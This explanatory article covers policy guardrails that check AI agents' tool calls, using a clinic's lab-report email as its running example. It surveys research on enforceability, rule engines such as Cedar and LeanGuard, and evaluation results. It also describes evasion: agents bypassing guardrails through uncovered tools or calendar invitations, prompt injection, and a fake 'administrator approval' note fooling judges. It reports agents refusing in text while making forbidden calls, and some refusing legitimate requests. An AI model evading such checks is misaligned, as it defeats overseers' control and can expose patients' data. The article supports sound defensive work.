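# Policy guardrails for AI agents: how they block actions, and how a deliberate block differs from a malfunction

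## How an AI agent acts and where a guardrail checks it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends. The model itself only produces text, so software called the host runs the model, carries out the actions it requests, and returns the results. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments. Depending on which functions the host offers, an agent can search a database, edit a file, pay an invoice, or send an email.

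Many of these actions have effects outside the conversation, and organisations that deploy agents care what those effects are. A policy states which actions the agent may take, which it may not, and which need a person's approval. A policy guardrail sits outside the agent and checks each proposed action against the policy before the action runs. Some guardrails apply written rules, and others use a second model to judge the action.

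Suppose a medical clinic runs an agent that handles correspondence, and a receptionist asks it to email a patient's lab report to an outside address. The clinic's policy allows lab reports to go only to addresses that staff have verified. If the address is verified and the mail system works, the agent sends the report. If the address is not verified, the guardrail blocks the email. If the address is verified but the mail server is down, the email fails even though the policy allows it. In both theGuardrail block and the server failure, the receptionist may see the same message saying that the email could not be sent.

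### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between the model and the developer's application. The model never runs anything. It emits a request, other software performs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. With a guardrail in place, one turn at the clinic goes like this:

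1. The host sends the model the receptionist's request and a list of available tools, with a name, a description and a schema of arguments for each.
2. The model, having found the lab report in an earlier turn, outputs a call to the email tool with a recipient, a subject line and an attachment. Its output stops there.
3. The host reads the call and checks its form. If an argument is missing, the host returns an error and the model can try again.
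4. The guardrail compares the call with the policy and returns a verdict.
5. If the verdict permits it, the host runs the email tool, which succeeds or fails. Otherwise the tool does not run.
6. The host writes the outcome into the conversation as text. The model continues from that text, either with another tool call or with a final answer.

*AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents nearly the same sequence as an algorithm for a working host. The algorithm sends the model separate messages for an invalid call, a denied call and a call that a person declined to confirm.

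A guardrail can block an action only after the model requests it and before the host executes it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) points out that monitoring products that log tool calls come too late, since they can record a command that deletes a database table, but only after the attempt. The timing clearly matters for email, because the clinic cannot recall a message from someone else's inbox.

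The last step, returning a result to the model, matters just as much because the model receives only what the host writes, with no direct access to the mail server or the guardrail. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a result as an identifier that matches it to the request, optional content (usually a short string) and an optional error flag. If the host doesn't include in that string why the call didn't go through, the model has to guess.

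### Allow, block, escalate

Guardrails return one of three basic verdicts: allow, which lets the call run; block, which stops it; or escalate, which holds it until a person approves or refuses. Jin and colleagues label these ALLOW, DENY and PROMPT, while Yuan and colleagues use allow, block and pending. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, add a fourth outcome, "transform", in which the system alters the call or redacts what comes back. At the clinic, that could mean removing an insurance number from the message before it goes out.

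Older systems only granted or denied access, but a system that controls actions can also escalate them to a person for a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves escalation for actions that are lawful but consequential, and has the system record the person's decision alongside the agent's proposal. A request to send forty patients' reports to one verified address might qualify, because no rule forbids it but someone should review it.

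Designs for holding an action differ in how long they can wait for a decision. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns a saved state. The application can store that state, collect a decision later and resume the same run. Yuan and colleagues suspend the agent completely and check for a decision every two seconds, with a five-minute limit. A doctor who opens the approval queue twice a day could work with the stored state, but would nearly always miss the five-minute limit.

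### Deciding and enforcing

Access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may use what, has long divided this work between two components. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them as the policy decision point, which evaluates the applicable policies to reach a decision, and the policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision when a request arrives. If a guard at a door phones an office to ask whether a visitor may enter, the office is the decision point and the guard is the enforcement point.

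Sigdel and Baral apply this arrangement to agents. Their enforcement point intercepts the tool call, passes it to the decision point with context such as earlier calls and the remaining budget, and then acts on the decision. At the clinic, the enforcement point is host code in front of the email tool, and the decision point is the program that consults the list of verified addresses. The clinic can therefore change its policy without rewriting the tool. However, separating the two points also means that the connection between them can fail. The enforcement point must then either block every call, which engineers call failing closed, or allow every call, which they call failing open.

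Older systems put the enforcement point between a user and a resource, such as a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* places it on the action, so that an agent with lawful access to data can still be stopped from sending it somewhere. The clinic's agent needs this kind of check because it is allowed to read the lab report as part of its job.

A guardrail can check only the calls that pass through it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) gives a formal proof that every call its guardrail allows satisfies the policy as written. But the agent could still cause a change the policy denies if the guardrail's information about the environment is inaccurate or if a consequential tool call bypasses the guardrail.

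Calls can miss the monitor in ordinary ways. If the clinic's agent also has a tool for running shell commands, it can send mail with a command-line program, and a check attached to the email tool won't run. OpenAI warns that in its toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool guardrails cover only the functions they are attached to. It advises putting the check next to the tool that creates the side effect. Some tools run outside the host. Anthropic executes web searches, page fetches and some code on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the developer's application receives any record of it. A guardrail inside the clinic's host cannot stop those calls.

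*Kairos* (2026) moves the check below the tool layer. It isolates the agent and monitors all traffic in and out of its environment, so coverage doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses. A monitor at the tool layer can check only the actions an agent declares.

### Prompts, refusals and text filters

Three other safeguards are often called guardrails or used in place of one. The most common is an instruction in the prompt, the text the host gives the model before the task begins. The clinic could write in the prompt that lab reports may go only to verified addresses.

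Putting the policy in an agent's prompt prevents most violations, but not all. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to induce forbidden calls. Each of these calls used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, such as making a transfer above a set limit. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out violations in more than 98% of these episodes. With the policy, it did so in 13% to 15%, which is still a poor rate for an agent that handles medical records. The agent also began to refuse about 9% of legitimate requests, having refused none without the policy.

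Rules in a prompt can fail because the model lacks the facts needed to apply them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a test that withheld such facts, in which rules in the prompt cut violations from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122. An instruction about verified addresses is of limited use to a model that cannot see which addresses are verified, but a guardrail can look them up. Prompt rules are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or email that the agent reads contains instructions of its own, and better information would not fix this. Jin and colleagues therefore do not treat natural-language instructions as a security boundary, and leave authority with the host.

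Training models to refuse harmful requests is a different safeguard, and a model that refuses a request in chat may still make an unsafe tool call when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) on five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They wrote matched versions of each request in finance, healthcare, education and law, some for plain chat and some with tools available, and used fixed code to detect 20 forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting with tools.

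Command R 7B had the lowest score in that range, 10%, because it rarely acted at all. It made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tested models are also fairly small and ran without planning or memory, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest commercial agents. Relying on refusals poses a more basic problem for the clinic, because emailing a lab report is not generally harmful and refusal training does not include the clinic's list of addresses.

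The last option is to filter what the model says. Such filters catch abusive language or leaked personal details, but a model's actions can differ from its reply. *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents cases in which a model declined a request in text while its tool calls attempted the forbidden action. With prompts that encouraged tool use, this happened in 211 of 266 text refusals by GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. A filter that read only the replies would have passed all 211. With prompts that stressed safety, the rate for a Claude model was 1%, so the gap varies widely with the model and the prompt.

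*NOMOS* (2026) treats the two kinds of check as complementary, since one governs text and the other governs tool calls. The clinic may well want both. It could also run a text filter over the body of an outgoing email. The filter would then act as a guardrail, because it would examine the arguments of a proposed action and could block that action.

### When the email does not go out

A model tends to receive a similar message whether a guardrail blocked an email or the email failed to send. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. A proposal to clarify it has tools report API failures, invalid inputs and "business logic errors" under a single error flag. If a host reports policy refusals the same way, the model can distinguish a refusal from a crashed server only by the wording, and "Error: message not sent" doesn't indicate which occurred.

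The model then passes the confusion on to the receptionist. In Anthropic's example of a weather service that is down, the model apologises, explains that the service is unavailable and suggests trying again later. A reply like that would be sensible if the mail server were broken, but it is bad advice after a refusal, because the receptionist will try again in an hour and get the same result, or conclude that the system is unreliable and send the report from her own account.

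After a tool failure, when the policy allowed an action but a tool couldn't complete it, the agent may need to retry or try another route. If the mail server stays down, the agent could offer to share the report through the clinic's patient portal, since the policy already permits this recipient to have it. After a deliberate block, when a guardrail applied the policy and refused the action, the agent should stop or ask someone who can verify the address, because sending the report through the portal would bypass the policy. The agent can choose correctly only if it knows why the action wasn't completed.

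A guardrail malfunction needs a different response. If the list of verified addresses fails to load or the checking program times out, somebody has to repair the guardrail. Rewording the email will not help, and the receptionist has nothing to justify. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reports a timeout of the automatic reviewer separately from a denial, and the agent receives a note that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a comparable message, listed under server errors, for cases where the software cannot determine whether an action is safe because a model is temporarily unavailable.

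Sending no explanation is worse than sending a vague one. *Kairos* requires its monitor to tell the agent when it refuses an action it had been holding, so that the agent does not carry on as if the action had happened. Without that message, the clinic's agent could note in the patient's chart that the report had been sent and close the task while the specialist was still waiting for it.

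## Which prohibitions can be enforced before an action runs

The clinic's rule about verified addresses is easy to enforce because the guardrail only has to look up an address in a list. Other rules a clinic might want are much harder, and some are impossible for any guardrail to enforce by blocking actions.

### Three grounds for stopping an action

A policy can block an agent's action because nobody may take it, because this agent lacks the authority, or because the action is risky enough to need approval. At a clinic, for example, a policy might forbid everyone from deleting the log of who opened which patient's record. It might let doctors, but not the agent, sign prescriptions. It might also let the agent send lab reports to a verified address but require a person's approval for a batch of forty.

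Distinguishing these prohibitions helps because they call for different next steps. An agent blocked from deleting the log has nobody to ask for permission. An agent blocked from signing a prescription should hand the work to a doctor, who will sign it. An agent blocked from sending forty reports can wait, and the same call can go through once someone approves it.

Guidance for organisations doesn't always separate actions outside an agent's authority from actions that need approval. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, defines unauthorised actions as those outside the agent's permitted scope or authority, and counts skipping a required approval among them. But one of its case studies separates the two. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers. The agent resolves about 60% of them by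 itself, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. Only employees handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems. This top tier is therefore a limit on the agent's authority, which the company plans to reconsider as safeguards improve.

### What makes an action risky

Approval rules depend on some measure of risk. IMDA divides risk into the likelihood of an error and the damage it would do. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests rating each tool low, medium or high according to whether it can change data, whether its actions can be reversed, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

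Irreversibility is the most important factor in deciding which actions to check beforehand, because staff can catch and undo a reversible mistake in a later review. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Outside contact also adds risk because the clinic loses control of whatever it sends out, and an agent that reads outside material is more exposed to prompt injection.

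The number of people affected is harder to capture in a rating for each tool. The clinic's email tool has the same rating whether it sends one report or four thousand, so the guardrail has to check the call's arguments to distinguish the two cases.

Actions that weaken security or erase records need particular caution because other safeguards rely on those records. Dayos lets its agent reset passwords without an engineer partly because a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's decisions every two weeks. If the agent could switch off logging, the reviewer would have nothing to audit, and Dayos would lose one of its reasons for letting the agent act alone.

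### Forbidding a call and forbidding an effect

The clinic wants to prevent effects, such as a patient's report reaching a stranger, but a guardrail checks calls, and many different calls can have the same effect. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) illustrates this problem with a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its author has identified every operation that sends a message, including any deep in the system. At the clinic, an agent without access to the email tool or the shell might still attach a report to a calendar invitation, or save it in a folder that syncs with an outside account.

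A list of forbidden calls therefore covers only those its author foresaw. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a guardrail with 170 rules for tool calls and shows how easily simple text matching fails. A rule that searches for the deletion command "rm" will miss a script that stores those two letters in a variable and then runs the variable. The guardrail rewrites commands in nine ways to expose such disguises. It also looks for seven dangerous sequences whose steps seem harmless individually, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and posting the result to a website.

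AgentTrust gave the correct verdict in 96.7% of 630 test scenarios, but Yang measured this after patching the rules and does not present it as a test on unseen cases. The figure is therefore weak evidence that AgentTrust would catch a new disguise. OpenAI advises developers to add guardrails as they encounter new failures, which is sensible but doesn't prevent the first occurrence of each failure.

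The clinic can reduce the problem by listing verified addresses instead of forbidden ones. An omission from the verified list is much easier to find and fix, because the guardrail blocks a legitimate email and the receptionist complains. If someone leaves an address off a list of forbidden ones, a report may go to the wrong address without anyone noticing.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a guardrail that checks every call can base its decisions only on what has happened so far and what the agent proposes to do next. Schneider worked out which policies a monitor with this information can enforce if it checks a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break the policy. An agent guardrail usually refuses a single call and lets the agent continue, but Schneider shows that adding this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

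For such a monitor to enforce a policy, three conditions must hold:

- An observer can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy of this kind a safety property, meaning roughly that some specified bad thing never happens. Let P be the set of runs that comply with the policy, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some step i such that σ[..i]τ is also outside P for every continuation τ. Every violating run therefore has a first step after which no continuation can comply, and the monitor must act just before that step.

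Schneider showed that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Some safety properties are unenforceable too. A monitor can always enforce a stricter policy instead, but it will then block some actions that the original policy allows, and in the extreme case it will block every action.

The rule against sending messages after reading a file passes the test. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where it rejects any attempt to send a message.

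### Consent before sending

The clinic's rule "never send a report before the patient has consented" works the same way. The monitor starts in a "no consent" state, in which it rejects every attempt to send a report. When staff record the patient's consent, the monitor moves to a state that allows sending, and it moves back if the patient withdraws consent. Every violation occurs at a definite moment, when the agent sends a report without consent, so the guardrail can block that call.

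Enforcing a limit on what a user has agreed to disclose requires a record of earlier disclosures, because several acceptable disclosures can add up to an unacceptable one. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Local Allow, Global Deny* with a calendar task in which every action passed its own check but the total disclosure could exceed what the user had agreed to. An agent built on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guardrail that compared each action with the declared purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guardrail that kept a running total eliminated the failures and blocked nothing in 120 control runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a guardrail, so how much a running total matters in practice depends on the model.

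### Reporting every abnormal result

"Every abnormal result is eventually reported to a doctor" may be the more important rule for patients, but a guardrail cannot enforce it by blocking actions. However long a result has gone unreported, the agent could still report it in the next step, so there is no step at which the rule has been irreversibly broken. Policies that require something good to happen eventually are called liveness properties. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but it cannot make the seller provide the service.

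A requirement with a deadline, such as "Report every abnormal result within 24 hours", is a safety property, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) shows why a monitor still cannot enforce it. The paper distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. A guardrail can alert someone as the deadline approaches, but blocking a call would not stop the deadline from passing.

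The clinic can enforce a related rule that the agent may not close a patient's file while an abnormal result is unreported. The guardrail can block the agent's attempt to close the file. This prevents the agent from wrongly marking the work as finished, but it could still leave the file open forever.

Another approach is to inspect the agent's plan before the agent acts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for a rule that an agent must resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. The agent writes its plan as a short program, and software converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take. A tool called a model checker then searches the whole map to test whether every path satisfies the rule. If one does not, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the agent can repair the plan.

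This goes beyond Schneider's limit because the checker examines all the plan's possible runs before any of them starts. The checker requires an agent that commits to a full plan in advance, and it can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. Even if a plan always includes a step to email the doctor, the mail server may not be working when that step runs.

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for agents, reports that enforcement intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but that in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

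### Using records only for treatment

The rule "use patient records only for treatment" also cannot be enforced before the action runs, but for a different reason. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, limits the purposes for which a clinic may use records without the patient's written authorisation. A tool call that opens a record looks the same whether the purpose is treatment or curiosity.

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines an action as being for a purpose, such as treatment, if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. An auditor sees only the actions, so she can never be sure of the purpose, but she can sometimes rule out every permitted purpose. In the paper's example, a doctor sends a patient's record to his private practice, which analyses X-rays. If he sends it before taking an X-ray, the practice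 has nothing to analyse, so the transfer cannot be for treatment.

Tschantz and colleagues automate this reasoning by modeling the possible actions and scoring how well each serves a purpose. If none of the best plans for treatment includes the action, the auditor concludes that it was not for treatment. A guardrail could use the same test to block some clear violations. However, the test assumes rational planning. Language models often take pointless steps, so an agent that opens an irrelevant record may just be confused.

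Pandey and colleagues define a purpose limit by what a disclosure depends on. Suppose a scheduling assistant may share when its user is free, but not why she is busy. In one run, she has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers a slot at 10. In another, her free slots are the same but the meeting is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers 11. Either offer is acceptable by itself, but comparing the two runs shows that the private reason affected the answer.

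This does not meet Schneider's condition that an observer can judge each run by itself. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these violations. A better model cannot fix this, because the information it would need is in the other run.

Their experiment with nine language models as judges illustrates the theorem. When the models were asked to approve actions one at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked something in 3 of its 30. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the violation every time, and one flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. A separate audit of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no such leak in 80 trials, so a well-behaved model may rarely cause the problem. However, a guardrail that checks one run at a time could not have confirmed that.

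An organisation can accept false alarms, audit many runs afterwards or compare runs as they happen. It can also keep the private information from the agent. The last option is probably the simplest for the clinic, because an agent that books appointments needs to see which slots are free but rarely needs the diagnoses of patients in the other slots.

### When the guardrail can be wrong

So far, the guardrail has always known the relevant facts, such as whether the patient consented. Often it has to make a judgement. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, identifies four ways in which agents complicate the older theory:

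- **Fallible judgements.** Deciding whether an email contains personal information may require a model, which makes mistakes.
- **Irreversible effects.** The guardrail cannot let a payment through and take it back later.
- **Unbounded data.** Calls can contain any name, amount or text, so the possible actions are endless.
- **Untrusted content.** A web page or email can influence what the agent proposes.

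Ray does not offer a single theorem that handles all four. Each result deals with some of them under its own assumptions.

Ray proves the result closest to Schneider's. It assumes that a guardrail receives correct answers to a fixed set of questions, and that the guardrail must stop every violation without ever altering a compliant sequence of actions. A guardrail can do this for exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise with its memory. Examples are a daily limit on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation does not qualify. Older theory allowed a monitor to hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a guardrail that must decide immediately cannot hold a legitimate payment without blocking it.

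Ray also shows that some rule languages are too expressive for any program to always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. This is true if rules can use two counters that go both up and down and can test them for zero. A program can determine this if the counters only go up, the rules compare them with fixed limits, as in spending caps, and the rules avoid certain interactions between counters.

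A guardrail that relies on a fallible judge has to trade off blocking permitted actions against missing prohibited ones. For each rate of missed actions, the information available to the guardrail sets a minimum rate of mistaken blocks. The clinic can lower that minimum only by giving the guardrail better information, such as the patient's consent record.

Even a small error rate adds up over repeated attempts. If a guardrail independently misses each violation with probability β, an agent that attempts H violations gets at least one through with probability 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a 5% miss rate and ten attempts, the probability is about 40%.

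### What "certified" promises

Ray uses "certified" in two limited senses. It can mean that a guardrail enforces a policy on every possible sequence of actions, given correct answers to the questions the policy depends on. It can also mean that the average risk of an unsafe episode stays below a chosen level, under stated statistical assumptions.

To get the second kind of certificate, the clinic would collect examples of violations, have the judge score them, and set the blocking threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. For a target risk δ over H actions, the permitted miss rate per action is δ/H. The main assumption is exchangeability, which here means that later violations are statistically like the examples.

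The certificate does not indicate how many legitimate actions the guardrail will block, and a guardrail that blocks everything qualifies. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, treating each instruction as a single decision. At a 5% target, the method had every judge block everything.

The small sample explains this. Only 35 of the instructions were violations, and Ray used half of them at a time to set the threshold. With n examples, the method adds a safety margin of 1/(n + 1), which is above 5% when n is 17 or 18, so even a perfect judge would have failed. For a 5% target over ten actions, the clinic would need at least 199 violations, unless it calibrated on whole episodes.

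The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration samples and episodes, so a clinic with an unlucky sample could face a higher risk. It does not cover attackers, who choose violations because they differ from the calibration examples. If an attacker can add text that raises the miss rate by at most η per action, the bound on risk over H actions rises from δ to δ + Hη. For ten actions and a 5% bound, an η of two percentage points would raise the bound to 25%. In Ray's test, one short note claiming an administrator's prior approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, at a fixed threshold.

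Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so tests on recorded actions cannot show how a guardrail will perform in use. Ray therefore ran a small agent 949 times, with and without guardrails. The strictest guardrail cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it stopped 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter one stopped 12% of calls and cut successful attacks to 30, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a separate set of 389 matched runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lighter guardrail, and 22 succeeded only with it.

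## Guardrails built from rules

When a guardrail can look up every fact its policy depends on, developers can write the policy as rules. A program then applies the rules the same way every time, without needing a model to judge the action.

### How rules produce a verdict

The simplest rules depend only on the tool's name. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* documents such a filter. A developer lists the tools to allow or deny, by exact name or by pattern, and chooses what happens to tools that match no rule.

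Checking only the tool's name is rarely enough, because the clinic's email tool can send a report to the right person or the wrong one. Sigdel and Baral replayed simulated sequences of tool calls after inserting misuse, such as file paths outside the permitted folder, into 20% of eligible calls. Lists of allowed and denied tools prevented none of the misuse. Adding limits on arguments and budgets prevented 60% of it, but the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 13%. The drop would probably be smaller for a real agent, which could try a permitted alternative after a block, because the simulated sequences were fixed in advance.

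Commercial products now include rules that check a tool call's arguments. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) announces a service that checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. In one AWS example, a rule lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds below $500.

Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no history. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) therefore uses other software to track a medical-records agent's session and pass the results to the rules. One rule limits the agent to a single patient per session: the software stores the first patient the agent looks up, and the rule blocks any call about someone else. Another rule blocks a medication order until the user has confirmed an allergy check, which the software detects from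 words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none" in the user's messages. The rules are a few lines long, so most opportunities for error are in the software that supplies their facts.

When several Cedar rules apply to the same call, one prohibition overrides any number of permits, so the order of the rules does not matter. If no rule matches, Cedar blocks the call, which engineers call default deny. AWS applies this default to its whole gateway, which blocks every tool call until a policy permits it. Mondl and colleagues instead begin with a rule that permits everything and then add prohibitions. A new tool may then run unchecked until someone writes a rule for it.

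### Two calls at the clinic

A small rule set for the clinic's agent could look like this:

1. Permit opening a patient's record and emailing a lab report.
2. For an email, require that staff have verified the recipient's address.
3. For an email, require that the patient has consented and has not withdrawn consent since.
4. Forbid changing or deleting the access log.
5. Escalate an email if the agent has already sent ten reports in the past hour.
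6. Block anything that no permit covers.

Suppose the agent proposes to email a patient's blood test to her cardiologist. The guardrail matches the email tool to rule 1 and reads the recipient and the patient's number from the arguments. It finds the address on the clinic's list and a current consent in the patient's file. The history shows three reports sent in the past hour, so rule 5 does not apply. Rule 4 concerns a different action. The guardrail therefore allows the email.

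An hour later, the agent reads a message asking for the same report to be sent to a new address, which the clinic's manager has supposedly verified. The agent proposes an email that satisfies rules 1 and 3, but the guardrail blocks the call under rule 2 because the new address is not on the list. The claim in the message has no effect because the guardrail checks only the list. If the agent then tries to attach the report to a calendar invitation, the guardrail blocks that too, under rule 6.

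No permit covers the log now, but Rule 4 would still protect it if someone later gave the agent a broad permit to manage files, because the prohibition would override that permit.

### LeanGuard's admission formula

*LEANGUARD* presents a guardrail, LeanGuard, that works in much the same way but comes with a mathematical proof. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a programming language whose software can also check proofs. Each policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. Let c stand for everything the guardrail considers, namely the proposed call, trusted evidence about it and the history. Then:

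allow(c) ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ … ∨ pₖ(c)) ∧ r₁(c) ∧ … ∧ rₘ(c) ∧ ¬f₁(c) ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ(c) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

The letters p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to the call. LeanGuard allows a call exactly when at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no evaluation error occurred. A call to a tool without a permit fails the first condition, so the formula denies it by default.

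The last condition prevents missing data from counting as permission. Suppose the clinic forbids emailing a report if the patient has withdrawn consent, but the consent record fails to load. A poorly written program might find no withdrawal and allow the email. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and blocks the email.

Rules about the past use three operators:

- PREVIOUS means that something was true at the preceding relevant event. The clinic could require that the agent's last action on a report was to open it.
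- ONCE means that a matching event happened at some earlier time, such as a member of staff verifying an address.
- SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since an earlier event. Rule 3 has this form, because the patient must not have withdrawn consent since giving it.

A policy author can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events about one user, conversation or resource. Without the second kind of restriction, opening one patient's report could satisfy a rule about another patient's report.

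### Trusted evidence and the soundness theorem

Before each decision, software called an adapter reads the facts LeanGuard needs from the database. LeanGuard does not accept facts from the agent or count text inside a tool's output as evidence. A user's confirmation covers one exact action with its arguments and works only once, so approval for one email cannot authorise a different one.

The guardrail also records each allowed call before the tool runs. If the mail server stops responding while the agent is sending the report, nobody may know whether it went out. But the call is already on record, so if the action is allowed only once, the guardrail blocks the agent from trying again.

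The researchers defined what every rule means in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Their soundness theorem proves that, for every policy and every history, the program that evaluates the rules allows a call only if the call satisfies the formula under that definition. Lean checks the proofs once, when developers build the policy, so no proof is needed while the agent works.

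The theorem does not prove that the rules match what the organisation wanted, that the adapter reports the database correctly, or that a conversation amounted to consent. In the experiments, a language model issued approvals in place of the customer's confirmation screen, and some were wrong, including one that omitted the customer's payment limit.

### Five kinds of violation

*LEANGUARD* reports tests on two benchmarks, τ²-bench and DTap, using agents built on five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. In τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company under written policies. The researchers turned the enforceable parts of those policies into 45 rules covering 43 tools. DTap tests agents with prompt injection attacks.

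The calls that LeanGuard stopped fall into five categories. A call can fall into more than one, so the columns add up to more than the 1,702 calls stopped on τ²-bench and the 24,461 stopped during attacks in six areas of DTap.

| Category | What is wrong with the call | τ²-bench | DTap attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Invalid invocation | The tool is not available to the agent, or an argument is missing or malformed | 551 | 14,207 |
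| State incompatibility | The current situation rules it out, as when a flight has already departed | 157 | 949 |
| Temporal incompatibility | A required earlier step is missing, such as identifying the customer | 411 | 2,545 |
| Authorisation failure | The agent lacks permission, or the customer does not own the item or has not approved the action | 572 | 14,688 |
| Policy prohibition | The policy forbids it even with approval, as with cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 | 1,254 |

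These figures count blocked attempts, not harm prevented. Nearly all the invalid calls on τ²-bench came from phone-company agents trying to use tools on the customer's device. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's policy accounted for 164 of the temporal violations. Agents also repeat blocked calls, so one mistake can be counted several times.

The authorisation failures are more worrying. They include 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation and 268 attempts to act on something the customer did not own. At the clinic, the equivalents would be sending a report without consent and opening the wrong patient's file.

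### What LeanGuard prevented and what it cost

Agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs on τ²-bench without LeanGuard, and none with it. The count of 33 may be too low because the researchers could not check consent from the recordings.

That zero follows from the design, since *LEANGUARD* counts violations with the same rules that the guardrail enforces. Task completion is more informative. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% when it explained its blocks, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when it didn't explain them.

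On DTap, LeanGuard reduced success on harmless tasks much more, from 53.1% to 12.5%. It cut the success rate of direct attacks, where the malicious instruction comes from the user, from 57.9% to 5.9%. For indirect attacks, where the instruction comes from material the agent reads, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%.

Agents completed fewer harmless tasks because of the permissions the researchers granted. Under the DTap policy, every effect of a call must match a specific permission, and sensitive changes also need a fresh confirmation. The researchers let each session read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything, so an agent asked to book a hotel could not succeed even if the booking was safe.

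The breakdown supports this explanation. Agents completed 1,918 harmless tasks without LeanGuard that they failed with it. In 992 of these, the first action LeanGuard blocked was a patient registration, and in another 810 some other change that lacked permission or approval. Only 103 first ran into missing data, an effect LeanGuard could not determine, or a similar error.

Success on harmless tasks fell from 66.6% to zero in travel and from 86.7% to zero in finance. The success rate of direct attacks in both areas also fell to zero, as expected when an agent cannot book or buy anything. The phone-company tasks rarely require changes, and there LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. This is good evidence that LeanGuard works for an agent that mostly looks things up. But the clinic's agent has to send emails,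 and *LEANGUARD* did not test how many attacks succeed on DTap once an agent has permission to make such changes.

LeanGuard allowed no state-changing call in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a manipulated diagnosis or a misstated bill, and a check on tool calls cannot prevent that kind of harm.

### Searching for a permitted call

Because LeanGuard's rules are programs, software can search for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable. The search tries up to 32 edits in order of preference and returns the first one that it can prove makes the call comply with the policy. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the search could reduce a proposed payment of 70 units to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

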